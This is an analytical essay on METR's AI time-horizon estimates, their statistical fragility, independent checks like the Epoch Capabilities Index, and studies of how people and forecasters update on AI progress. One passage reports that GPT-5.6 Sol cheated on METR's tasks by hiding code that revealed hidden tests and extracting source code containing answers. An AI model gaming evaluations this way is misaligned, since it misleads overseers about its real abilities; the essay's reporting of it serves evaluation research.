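METR put Opus 4.6's horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes using all the tasks, but at 7 hours 11 minutes without the roughly 15% that are public. Most of the difference came from a handful of AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the result simply shows how much a few tasks can matter. Measured from Opus 4.5's January figure, the higher estimate implies a doubling time of about two months, while the lower one implies nearly six.

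The shape of the fitted curve can make a model's estimated horizon fall when its results improve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Those failures had made the curve slope gently. Without them, it dropped more steeply and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

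Errors in the human times probably bias the estimate in the same direction. METR calculates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its staff's estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are likely to be ones whose times came out too high. METR's rough correction for this lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, though METR stresses that the size of the correction is very uncertain. Nearly all these alternative estimates fall within the published interval of 5 to 66 hours, so they are reasons to trust the interval and to stop quoting the 12-hour figure as exact.

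Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model that METR added to the chart in May 2026, has an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The lower end is below the central estimate for Opus 4.6, and the upper end is more than two doublings above it. METR added a warning at the same time that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

In June 2026 a new difficulty appeared. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

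| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about 20 months of growth at one doubling every 131 days. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may be too harsh, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

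METR considered none of the three figures robust. It based its judgment that Sol was not far beyond other leading models partly on scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to assess one model when the measurement has failed, but nobody can then use Sol as evidence about the trend, because METR relied on the trend to judge how good Sol was.

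METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, uses a suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing figures from The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. That doubling time, about 110 days, is longer than January's 88.6 days and almost the same as the 108.9 days on METR's original tasks.

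Astra came out about seven months after Opus 4.6. From a starting point of 12 hours, January's three doubling times project a best horizon of about 25, 37 or 63 hours by then. A 40-hour working week is closest to the middle projection. The match is only suggestive because the tasks have changed and the starting point was so uncertain, but it does not support the fastest projection.

### Whether every doubling is the same size

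Every doubling of the time horizon covers the same distance on METR's chart, so a claim that the line has become steeper assumes that going from 4 minutes to 8 minutes takes about as much progress as going from 4 hours to 8 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026) by reanalyzing METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

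They compared their methods with a simple baseline, in which each doubling of the human time lowers a system's log-odds of success by the same amount:

log-odds of success = ability − slope × log₂(human time)

Ability varies from system to system and the slope is the same for all. METR's published method also lets the slope vary, but METR had found that the version with one shared slope predicts better. Nguyen and Fithian's Model 1 keeps the shared slope and replaces the straight-line relationship with a flexible curve *f*:

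log-odds of success = ability − slope × *f*(log₂(human time))

The curve represents how hard tasks of a given length are for AI systems in general. It can rise quickly in some places and slowly in others, but it can't fall.

Model 2 is an item response model that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Each task's difficulty is made up of the value of *f* for its length, an effect shared by similar tasks, and an individual deviation. The model also accounts for repeated attempts at a task tending to end the same way. If attempts were independent, as the baseline assumes, a system would succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of tasks. The real figure is 83%, so running a system six or eight times on one task provides much less information than testing it on six or eight different tasks.

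Flexible models can fit past data well and still predict badly, so Nguyen and Fithian scored each method on tasks it had not been fitted to. They split METR's 79 families of similar tasks into five groups, then predicted the results for each group in turn after fitting each method to the other four. They used four scoring rules, two for the predicted probabilities as a whole and two for the horizons near 50% and 80%, and weighted the tasks in three ways. Both new models had better average scores than the baseline on all 12 combinations of scoring rule and weighting. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual systems the difference was too small to separate from chance.

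The important result is that *f* is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, although it is close to a straight line over most of the range. For an AI system, METR's half-hour tasks are therefore hardly more difficult than its two-minute tasks. A system that can do half of the 3-minute tasks needs only a little more ability to do half of the 30-minute ones. It needs a much larger gain in ability to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which is also a tenfold increase.

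Suppose, using invented numbers, that difficulty rises by 0.2 units per doubling on the flat stretch and by 1 unit elsewhere. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so the first jump, on the flat stretch, requires about 0.7 units of additional ability and the second requires 3.3. If ability grew steadily, the first jump would take a fifth as long as the second, and a reader of the chart would see rapid progress followed by a slowdown.

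The leading systems crossed the flat stretch just when progress appears to have sped up, going from a horizon of about 4 minutes (GPT-4, in 2023) to 40 minutes (o1, at the end of 2024). But another result in the same paper counts against the flat stretch as the explanation for the steepening. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted their estimates of each leading system's *ability*, without converting them into hours. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and better than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did.

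Crossing the flat stretch would distort a chart of correctly estimated horizons more than it distorts METR's, because METR's method draws a straight line through that stretch. This makes its horizons there somewhat wrong, but the method uses each system's results on all the tasks, so it produces something close to a measure of ability labeled in minutes. If METR's published line became steeper in 2024, ability on these tasks probably grew faster as well.

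Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, which they call "entirely empirical," and none of their models uses release dates. For the most capable systems, all three methods give nearly the same curves, so the most recent part of the trend line changes little. They warn that difficulty isn't guaranteed to keep rising in a straight line for tasks that take humans more than a day, and that another flat stretch there would make the horizon jump without much gain in ability. METR has now moved into that range.

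### Whether the human times distort the slope

Witkin makes a more basic objection that the data on human times are too poor to support any conclusion. METR's original set included 97 tasks from a collection called HCAST, which it timed using 286 successful human attempts, or about three per task. It found most of the people through its staff's professional contacts. It paid them by the hour, with bonuses for success and for being the fastest, so someone who didn't expect to be the fastest could earn more by working slowly. METR also found that the engineers who maintain its own code were 5 to 18 times faster than its contractors on real problems from that code.

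These are good reasons to distrust the hours on the axis, but they matter less for the slope. If every human time is five times too long, every horizon is too, and on a logarithmic axis the whole line moves up without becoming steeper. Witkin answers that the errors are unlikely to be uniform. Expertise can't save much time on a task of a few minutes, but it may save a lot on one that takes all day. More accurate timings would then reduce the times for long tasks most and make the line shallower.

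An invented example shows how large that effect could be. Suppose METR's 4-minute tasks really take 4 minutes, but an expert would finish its 12-hour tasks in 4 hours. The rise from 4 minutes to 12 hours is 7.5 doublings, and the rise from 4 minutes to 4 hours is 5.9, so a doubling time of 131 days would become 166 days. It would return to 196.5 days only if an expert could finish the 12-hour tasks in about two hours. METR's maintainers were faster than its contractors by a similar factor, but they were working on code they already knew. METR deliberately measures people who are new to a project, so much of that difference comes from how it defines task length.

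METR concedes part of Witkin's point in its own note on limitations. The note's author argues that errors related to task length hardly affect the long-run doubling time, because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000. But a colleague, Tom Cunningham, pointed out that the times for most long tasks are only estimates, so a systematic error in them could lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

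Both arguments are right, but about different periods. Horizons doubled about 15 times between GPT-2, whose horizon was about a second, and Opus 4.6. An error of half a doubling at the top of the range is 3% of that total. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, horizons doubled 2.4 times, so the same error is a fifth of the total. The evidence that horizons have grown exponentially since 2019 is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how much faster they grew in one year.

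In late November 2026, an analyst writing as ErnestScribbler (2026) tried to settle the question in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR ignores, made the horizons 28 to 47% longer. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

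At least for the trend, this is strong evidence against Witkin's claim that we can learn almost nothing from the chart. The one gap is that ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for short tasks, and the real line would be steeper than the published one, the opposite of what Witkin expects.

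Witkin also argues that AI systems may have memorized some answers. He estimates that nearly two-thirds of the HCAST tasks carry some risk of having leaked into training data. Memorization could steepen the trend line if more of the tasks had leaked into later models' training data. METR's comparison of private and public tasks is a partial check on this. When METR removed the public tasks, models' 50% horizons generally changed by only 5 to 10%, with the exception of Opus 4.6.

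METR admits two other limitations that are harder to test. Its designers mostly build tasks that models can't yet do but may manage within a year or two, which could favor the kinds of work where progress is about to be fast. Developers can also train models on any task that a computer can grade. Both could make the trend line steeper than progress in software work generally, even if the statistics are correct.

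The choice of tasks affects the level of the time horizon. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight. On a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's payment, which ought to reflect how long the job takes, had no relation to whether a model succeeded.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on METR's tasks

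The best independent check is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines about 40 benchmarks and doesn't rely on measurements of how long tasks take humans. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI used data through December 2025 and found that the best score rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before.

Ho and colleagues found that horizons grow roughly exponentially with capability, so if capability is improving 1.9 times as fast, as Epoch AI found, METR's doubling time should fall by the same factor, from 196.5 days to about 103. METR's figures for the period since 2024 are 109 days on the original tasks and 89 on the enlarged set. Both are close to the predicted figure, considering that METR's long-run figure already includes the fast period. The two measures cover many of the same models, so an unusually lucky run of releases could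 affect both. Faulty timings or an odd choice of programming tasks could not affect both measures. If Epoch AI picked April 2024 because the line bends there, the stricter test for a chosen breakpoint applies to its finding too.

The ECI has shown no general speed-up since then. With data to September 2026, Epoch AI put the pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Astra scored about 166 thirteen months later, which is 15 points a year. The record suggests that the pace changed once, in 2024, and has been fairly steady since, so anyone who expects it to double again is extrapolating from a single event.

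METR's investigation of Anthropic is the strongest evidence for a second speed-up. Its estimate, reported by The Indian Express, is 1.9 times the earlier pace, and the interval around it is well above 1, the value for no change. But the scores are on Anthropic's own index and cover one company, and a year is a short time to measure a slope.

A single large improvement can also look like a change of pace. After a one-time step, later models run parallel to the old trend line at a higher level, whereas after a real change of slope they keep moving further above it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, accepts that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see a single step at Mythos and no other change. Three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, make that reading much harder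 to defend and raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. But if METR dated these models by the end of training and older ones by release, that difference alone would steepen the trend line.

METR also looked for what caused the speed-up, which a trend line doesn't show. It ruled out faster growth in computing power. As Rodriguez explains, it concluded that hiring, new data and a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but couldn't account for how long it has lasted. Its best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. If so, there is a reason to expect the faster pace to continue. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public version, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment.

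A speed-up inside Anthropic is compatible with a steady public ECI. Unreleased models don't appear on the public chart, and one company can gain on its rivals without the best available system improving any faster.

### Which claims of acceleration hold up

The data support the claim that measured capabilities have grown faster since about 2024 than they did before. METR's original and enlarged task sets both show the increase, as does the ECI, which uses different tasks. The known errors in the human times would have to be large and lopsided to remove it. The growth rate probably rose to between 1.5 and 2 times its earlier level. The case would be weaker on METR's tasks alone, because the interval for the original set since 2023 includes the possibility of no change.

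The data don't support using a doubling time of 88.6 days in a forecast. That estimate comes from the shortest period, has no published uncertainty interval and changed by almost 20% when METR changed its tasks, and the pace reported in November is slower. A doubling time of 110 to 130 days is easier to defend. At that rate, a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 would grow to between 84 and 120 hours a year later, before any allowance for the uncertainty in the 12 hours.

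Public benchmarks also don't show that progress sped up again in 2026. The results for Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol are compatible with a trend line that bends upward, stays straight or bends downward, so a reader who took any of them as proof of new momentum was mistaking noise for a trend. The evidence for a speedup is much stronger for Anthropic's internal models, on the kinds of work that Anthropic's benchmarks measure.

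There is even less evidence about ordinary work. Naam reports that the length of tasks AI completed in OpenAI's own research, at an 80% success rate, grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This is a reason not to assume that a steeper benchmark line means faster gains at work, but four months is too short to establish either a slowdown or a boom.

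## Whether people revise their expectations when shown evidence about AI

Researchers have tested how people's beliefs about AI change after they read an expert forecast, see a system's answer to one question, or look through a run of right and wrong predictions. No published experiment seems to have shown people an AI benchmark line with and without its history, so nobody has measured a momentum effect for AI directly. The existing studies are still relevant because a rising line can distort a forecast only if people treat what they learn about AI today as a guide to what it will do next, and sometimes they hardly do.

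### Expert forecasts and beliefs about jobs

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults for *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, a Journal of Politics article summarized by Menon's university (UC Merced, 2025). Three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in a wide range of jobs, from software engineers to nurses. The forecasts were identical except for the date, which was 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group saw no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, and rated their worry about job loss and their support for various policies.

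Reading a forecast about automation had little effect on people's views, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Those who read one expected automation somewhat sooner and worried slightly more, but their opinions on retraining programs and a universal basic income hardly changed. Only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly on its own. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more believable than a warning of imminent disruption.

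The study was large enough to detect a modest effect. If the four groups were equal, each had about 610 people, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between two of them. A 3-point gain in Barnfield's polls had an effect of about 0.25 standard deviations. But Menon and Zhang gave people a conclusion without the evidence for it, and people who distrust experts can dismiss a predicted date more easily than a set of scores. The outcomes were also about jobs, the forecast target least directly tied to benchmark scores, so someone could see a steep trend line and expect much higher scores without worrying about work.

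People sometimes revise their beliefs about automation. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave randomly chosen people in the United States and Germany scientific information about automation's likely effects on the labor market. The information reduced their concern, though the response depended on their prior beliefs.

Experts' initial views differ widely too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers, and 42% agreed that human-level AI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Field then randomly assigned them one of four short readings, including a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and asked the same questions again. With about 28 people per reading, the study could reliably detect a difference between two readings only if it was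 about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more. The readings also differed in author, tone and subject, so even a large difference wouldn't show what had persuaded people.

### Judging AI by what people find hard

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) showed people how an AI system had performed. They argue that people judge AI as they would judge a person, assuming that tasks hard for people are also hard for AI.

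For people, this way of judging makes sense. Suppose that a strong student solves 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and that a weak student solves 80% and 10%. (The numbers are invented.) A teacher who begins with no idea whether a student is strong or weak should conclude the following from one answer:

| Result on one problem | Chance that the student is strong |
|---|---|
| Fails an easy problem | 9% |
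| Fails a hard problem | 31% |
| Solves an easy problem | 55% |
| Solves a hard problem | 86% |

The same reasoning fails if the system does equally well on problems people find easy and problems they find hard. Dreyfuss and Raux found this when they gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international math test to ChatGPT 3.5. It solved 82%, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success on a problem was not correlated with how many people got that problem wrong.

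They then paid 911 participants to predict how ChatGPT would do on a problem, and 222 to predict how a randomly chosen person would do. After seeing a result on a different problem, participants predicted the original one again. They expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find hard, but their estimates fell with difficulty only about half as steeply as estimates for a person did. They also lowered their estimates more after ChatGPT failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one, and raised them more after it solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one.

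A longer experiment tested whether experience would correct the mistake. In 60 rounds, participants chose whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and then saw whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard ones. At the end, 34% of participants chose the AI for everything. When Dreyfuss and Raux described the AI as a "black box" and removed its name and other humanlike features, only 15% did.

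People also lose more trust in an AI system when it fails in ways they don't expect. In a field experiment, about 900 current or expectant parents saw real mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers were equally useless, but one group saw misunderstandings that a person might have made, and the other saw stranger ones. The stranger mistakes lowered parents' beliefs about the chatbot's performance by 80% more. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who saw them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more human mistakes.

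These participants saw single results, so the experiments measured reactions to a system's level of ability, not to its rate of improvement. They suggest that the choice of tasks affects how impressive a benchmark result looks. A 10-point gain on research mathematics may raise expectations more than a 10-point gain on puzzles that most people can solve, regardless of which gain is better evidence of general progress. People may also assume too readily that a good score means the system will do well at other kinds of work, as the participants who used the AI for everything did.

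On METR's chart, judging AI ability by how hard tasks are for people is less of a mistake, because tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI systems too. The main exception Nguyen and Fithian found was among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. A reader who takes success on 12-hour tasks as a sign of high ability is therefore mostly right, at least about METR's own tasks.

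In Dreyfuss and Raux's theoretical model of how this habit affects people's use of AI as it improves, people adopt AI later than they should and then use it even for tasks that people do better. If forecasts follow the same pattern, the same person could see a rising trend line and expect too little progress for years, then too much soon afterwards. The experiments didn't follow anyone long enough to test this.

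### Runs of success

*Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) is the closest study to a momentum experiment. Its 900 participants all saw the same 24 sequences of eight successes and failures, but one group learned that the sequences came from stock-market predictions by ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, another from a human forecaster's predictions, and a third from rolls of dice. After each sequence, participants decided whether to count on the next outcome being a success.

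Many of the sequences were mirror images of each other, for example (1 is a success and 0 a failure):

- 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 1
- 1 1 1 1 0 1 0 1

Both contain six successes, but the run of four comes at the end of one and at the beginning of the other. If the predictor has a constant chance of success, the order is irrelevant. Someone who begins by treating every success rate as equally likely should give both predictors a 70% chance of succeeding next:

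(6 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 70%

Preferring the sequence that ends well is a distortion if the predictor's skill is constant, but sensible if that skill changes over time, because the recent run then deserves more weight. The same difficulty arises with polls.

Participants relied most on the number of past successes when they thought the predictions came from a person, less when they thought they came from AI, and least when they thought they came from dice. They strongly expected runs of dice results to reverse (the gambler's fallacy), but reacted to runs by AI and by people in about the same way. So people who see an AI system succeed repeatedly probably don't think it is due for a failure, which removes one reason they might discount a rising benchmark line.

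The experiment by Herold and colleagues can't show whether people would extend a trend line too far. Each sequence of predictions came from a single source, with no new models along the way, and each prediction either succeeded or failed, so participants never saw performance improve gradually. The experiment also held the total number of successes constant, whereas a test of the momentum effect has to hold the current level of performance constant.

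### How surveys and committed forecasters moved

People who regularly forecast AI have seen the benchmark charts. If apparent momentum matters, their forecasts should have changed as the trend lines rose. Many did, but some did not, and the changes were not all in the same direction.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compared answers that the same 49 machine learning researchers gave in 2016 and 2019, before large language models became well known. Their forecasts for human-level AI were stable, but their forecasts for nearer milestones moved closer. In larger surveys, the median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 in results published in 2018 to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Sarma and colleagues call it an open question whether that shift was a response to progress or a continuation of an old tendency to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. That tendency alone is a poor explanation,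 because the earlier median was more than 40 years ahead. But the surveys had different respondents, which could account for some of the shift.

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids that problem by asking the same people again. Its panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The panel answered in the summer of 2025 and again between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these averages for people who answered both times (superforecasters are people with strong forecasting records):

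| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Participants differed a lot in ways the averages don't show. About three-quarters stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. Some of this movement is probably due to carelessness or changes of mood, since people seldom give exactly the same answer twice. Still, a substantial minority expected less from AI after nine months of rapid benchmark gains than they had before.

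*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains why two AI Futures Project forecasters brought forward their predictions for an "automated coder", an AI that its developer would value more than all its human software engineers put together. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimate of METR's current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. The forecasters also mention fast-growing revenue from Anthropic's programming tool, and AI company researchers who expected automation even sooner than they did.

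A simplified calculation shows how much the slope contributed to Kokotajlo's revision:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

The longest 80% horizon on METR's chart when the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey opened was 1.5 hours. With 2,000 working hours in a year, the waiting times are:

| Doubling time | Required horizon of 3 years | Required horizon of 1 year |
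|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 66 months | 57 months |
| 4 months | 48 months | 42 months |

Together, the two changes bring the forecast forward by 24 months. The faster doubling time accounts for between two-thirds and three-quarters of that, depending on which change is applied first. Kokotajlo's actual dates are earlier because AI Futures' model lets growth speed up. But part of the faster doubling time came from METR's new set of tasks and further analysis of old data, not from new models.

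By August 2026 the same forecasters had moved most of the weight away from time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They assume that uplift minus 1, the gain over working without AI, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 now, that the gain doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20:

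5 months × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

That gives a date around May 2028, close to his April forecast. But the starting level is very uncertain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound on present uplift, and the wait from that level would be 44 months.

Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating time horizons, uplift and revenue gave him almost the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs to each method. The forecasters concede that they may have unconsciously picked values that fit their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first.

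Lifland and Brendan Halstead also adjust their models' forecasts using their own judgment. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model, and thinks this has served him well in the past. Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he thought was too confident and lowered to 60%. Both adjustments resemble trend damping, even though critics accuse these forecasters of extending trend lines too readily.

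On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, while benchmark scores rose. The median can move later even if forecasters haven't lost confidence. If they think AI has the same chance of reaching a milestone in each coming year, their median wait stays constant, so the date moves 11 months later when 11 months pass without the milestone. The median can also shift because different people are forecasting, and a question's conditions may require abilities that popular benchmarks don't test.

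### Why revisions can't isolate momentum

When a model scores above the trend line, it raises the current level and often steepens the fitted slope. In the formula for waiting time, the higher level reduces the number of doublings still to come and the steeper slope reduces the doubling time, so a forecaster who brings a date forward may be responding to either. In Kokotajlo's case, the same model also led him to lower his estimate of how much capability automation requires.

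On May 8, three days before the spring survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, about double the previous record. Comparing panelists who answered before and after that date would not isolate the effect of momentum, because late respondents may differ from early ones and the new data point showed both a higher level and a recent gain.

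Forecasters' prior expectations matter just as much. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters agreed that a score above human performance on the day-long tasks of RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research work, would be weak evidence about whether AI research was about to speed up. Many of them already expected AI to saturate the benchmark by 2027. When the next model lands exactly on a trend, forecasters who doubted the trend will revise a lot, while those who had fully accepted it won't revise at all.

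People with opposite beliefs about a trend line can therefore both revise their expectations very little. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* quotes Witkin, who distrusts the data behind METR's graph, as saying that the proper update on it "is zero". Someone who relied completely on the line and used it to predict the new result correctly would also update by zero. To isolate reactions to the slope, a study would have to compare people who saw different histories but the same current score.

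### The missing experiment

Two registered trials may come closer to that comparison. *Anticipating AI* (Fossett, 2026) is an experiment on beliefs about technological progress and decisions about what to learn, due to end on September 30, 2026. Its public registration hides the design so that participants can't learn it. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026) describes a June 2026 experiment that randomly assigned people to one of three videos and measured their expectations about jobs and income, but not about benchmark scores.

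A direct test could be fairly simple. Every participant would see an unnamed benchmark on which the best AI system now scores 60%, and the groups would differ only in the history they saw. The last two columns give the forecast for six months from now under two simple rules:

| Group | Best score at three-month intervals | Least-squares line | Last gain repeats each quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 60% | none | none |
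| Flat | 60, 60, 60, 60, 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Steady rise | 40, 45, 50, 55, 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Late jump | 40, 40, 40, 40, 60% | 60% | 100% |

Comparing the group shown the steady rise with the group shown the flat line would measure the momentum effect. Both groups see a history, so neither has more reason than the other to think the researchers want them to use it. Comparing the flat-line group with the group shown no history would show what people assume about a benchmark's past when they aren't told.

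The late jump is useful because the two rules give very different forecasts for it. A straight line fitted to all five scores is at 52% on the date of the latest score, well below the score itself, and reaches 60% six months later. Repeating the latest gain gives 100% by then. Answers from this group would show whether people rely on the whole history or mostly on the latest step, which answers about the steady rise can't show.

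Participants should answer separate questions about the next score, the underlying skill and the effects on work. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI later also tended to expect slower gains on benchmarks, but a person can hold one of these beliefs without the other. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who expects human-level AI to take decades, disagree largely about how well benchmarks measure progress toward it. A single question about AI's future would not separate that disagreement from the effect of the trend line.

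The score question should ask about several dates, since people can overreact in their short-run forecasts but expect the trend to weaken later. Payment should depend on accuracy. If it falls with the square of the error, for example, people do best by reporting the score they expect on average. Measuring accuracy requires real outcomes, so researchers could use stretches of past benchmark data for which the later scores are already known. They could remove the names and dates so that even experienced forecasters can't recognize the chart.

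The number of participants depends on how large an effect the researchers expect. For a simple comparison of two groups, with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Here *d* is the effect in standard deviations. Barnfield's effect for a 3-point gain was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which gives about 250 people per group, or 1,000 for all four. That may be too few. If the effect is half as large for an unfamiliar benchmark, as it roughly was for the unfamiliar Canadian parties, each group needs about 1,000 people. Testing whether experts respond differently from the public requires more people than detecting a single effect of the same size, because it means estimating the difference between two effects. If that difference were also a quarter of a standard deviation, the study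 would need about 500 people in each of four groups, including 1,000 experts in total.

These numbers would show that apparent momentum affects forecasts. To show that it distorts them, the researchers would also need to know what usually happens after each kind of history. They could collect past cases in which the record on a benchmark stood near 60%, sort them into flat lines, steady rises and late jumps, and measure how far each record rose over the following six months.

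## Whether forecasts of benchmark scores have been too high or too low

Most forecasts of benchmark scores whose target dates have passed were too low, although the errors were much smaller for 2025 than for 2022. If apparent momentum inflates forecasts, they would tend to be too high instead. Unlike the poll experiments, these forecasts were about AI, but nobody controlled what the forecasters saw, so it is hard to tell how much a rising trend line contributed to the errors.

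### The contests of 2021 to 2023

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on two benchmarks that AI systems then found hard. MATH consists of problems from high-school math contests, and MMLU of multiple-choice questions on a wide range of academic and professional subjects. The first forecasts came due a year later, and the newsletter Planned Obsolescence recounts how badly they did:

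| Benchmark | Best score in mid-2021 | Forecast for June 30, 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 7% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 67.5% |

The forecasters thought a score above 20% on MATH was extremely unlikely, and Steinhardt had expected even slower progress. Then Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, raised the record from 7% to 50% in one step.

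Scores had hardly risen when the Hypermind forecasters answered, so their low forecasts don't show that they gave too little weight to a rising trend. The best score on MATH was about 7% when the benchmark came out in January 2021 and still 7% when they answered. On MMLU it was 44% in September 2020 and 44% the following summer. Extending those trends would have given forecasts of 7% and 44%. The forecasters predicted 6 points more than that on MATH and 13 points more on MMLU, but their forecasts still turned out 38 and 10 points too low.

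Forecasts can be too low even when there is a momentum effect, for the same reason. Readers who saw the invented benchmark A rise from 40% to 60% forecast 75%, while readers who saw a flat line forecast 62%. If the score then reaches 82%, both forecasts were too low, but the rising line still raised expectations by 13 points. The momentum effect is the difference between the two groups' forecasts, so it doesn't depend on readers' starting expectations or the later score, both of which affect the forecast error.

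Forecasters did better the following year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) grades the predictions he published in July 2022 for the end of June 2023. To make them, he had looked at overall trends and estimated how much specific improvements, such as larger models and better prompting, would add to scores. His forecast was slightly too high for MATH, where the result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and slightly too low for MMLU, where GPT-4's 86.4% fell at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did.

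Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. When Steinhardt published his own forecast, their median prediction for a year later was 72.5%. By his calculation, combining two existing methods would probably have given 74.2% already. A participant who commented on his post suspected that Hypermind's plot of current scores anchored less informed forecasters to those scores. That is only a guess, but a chart can lower expectations as well as raise them.

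### Superforecasters and AI experts in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

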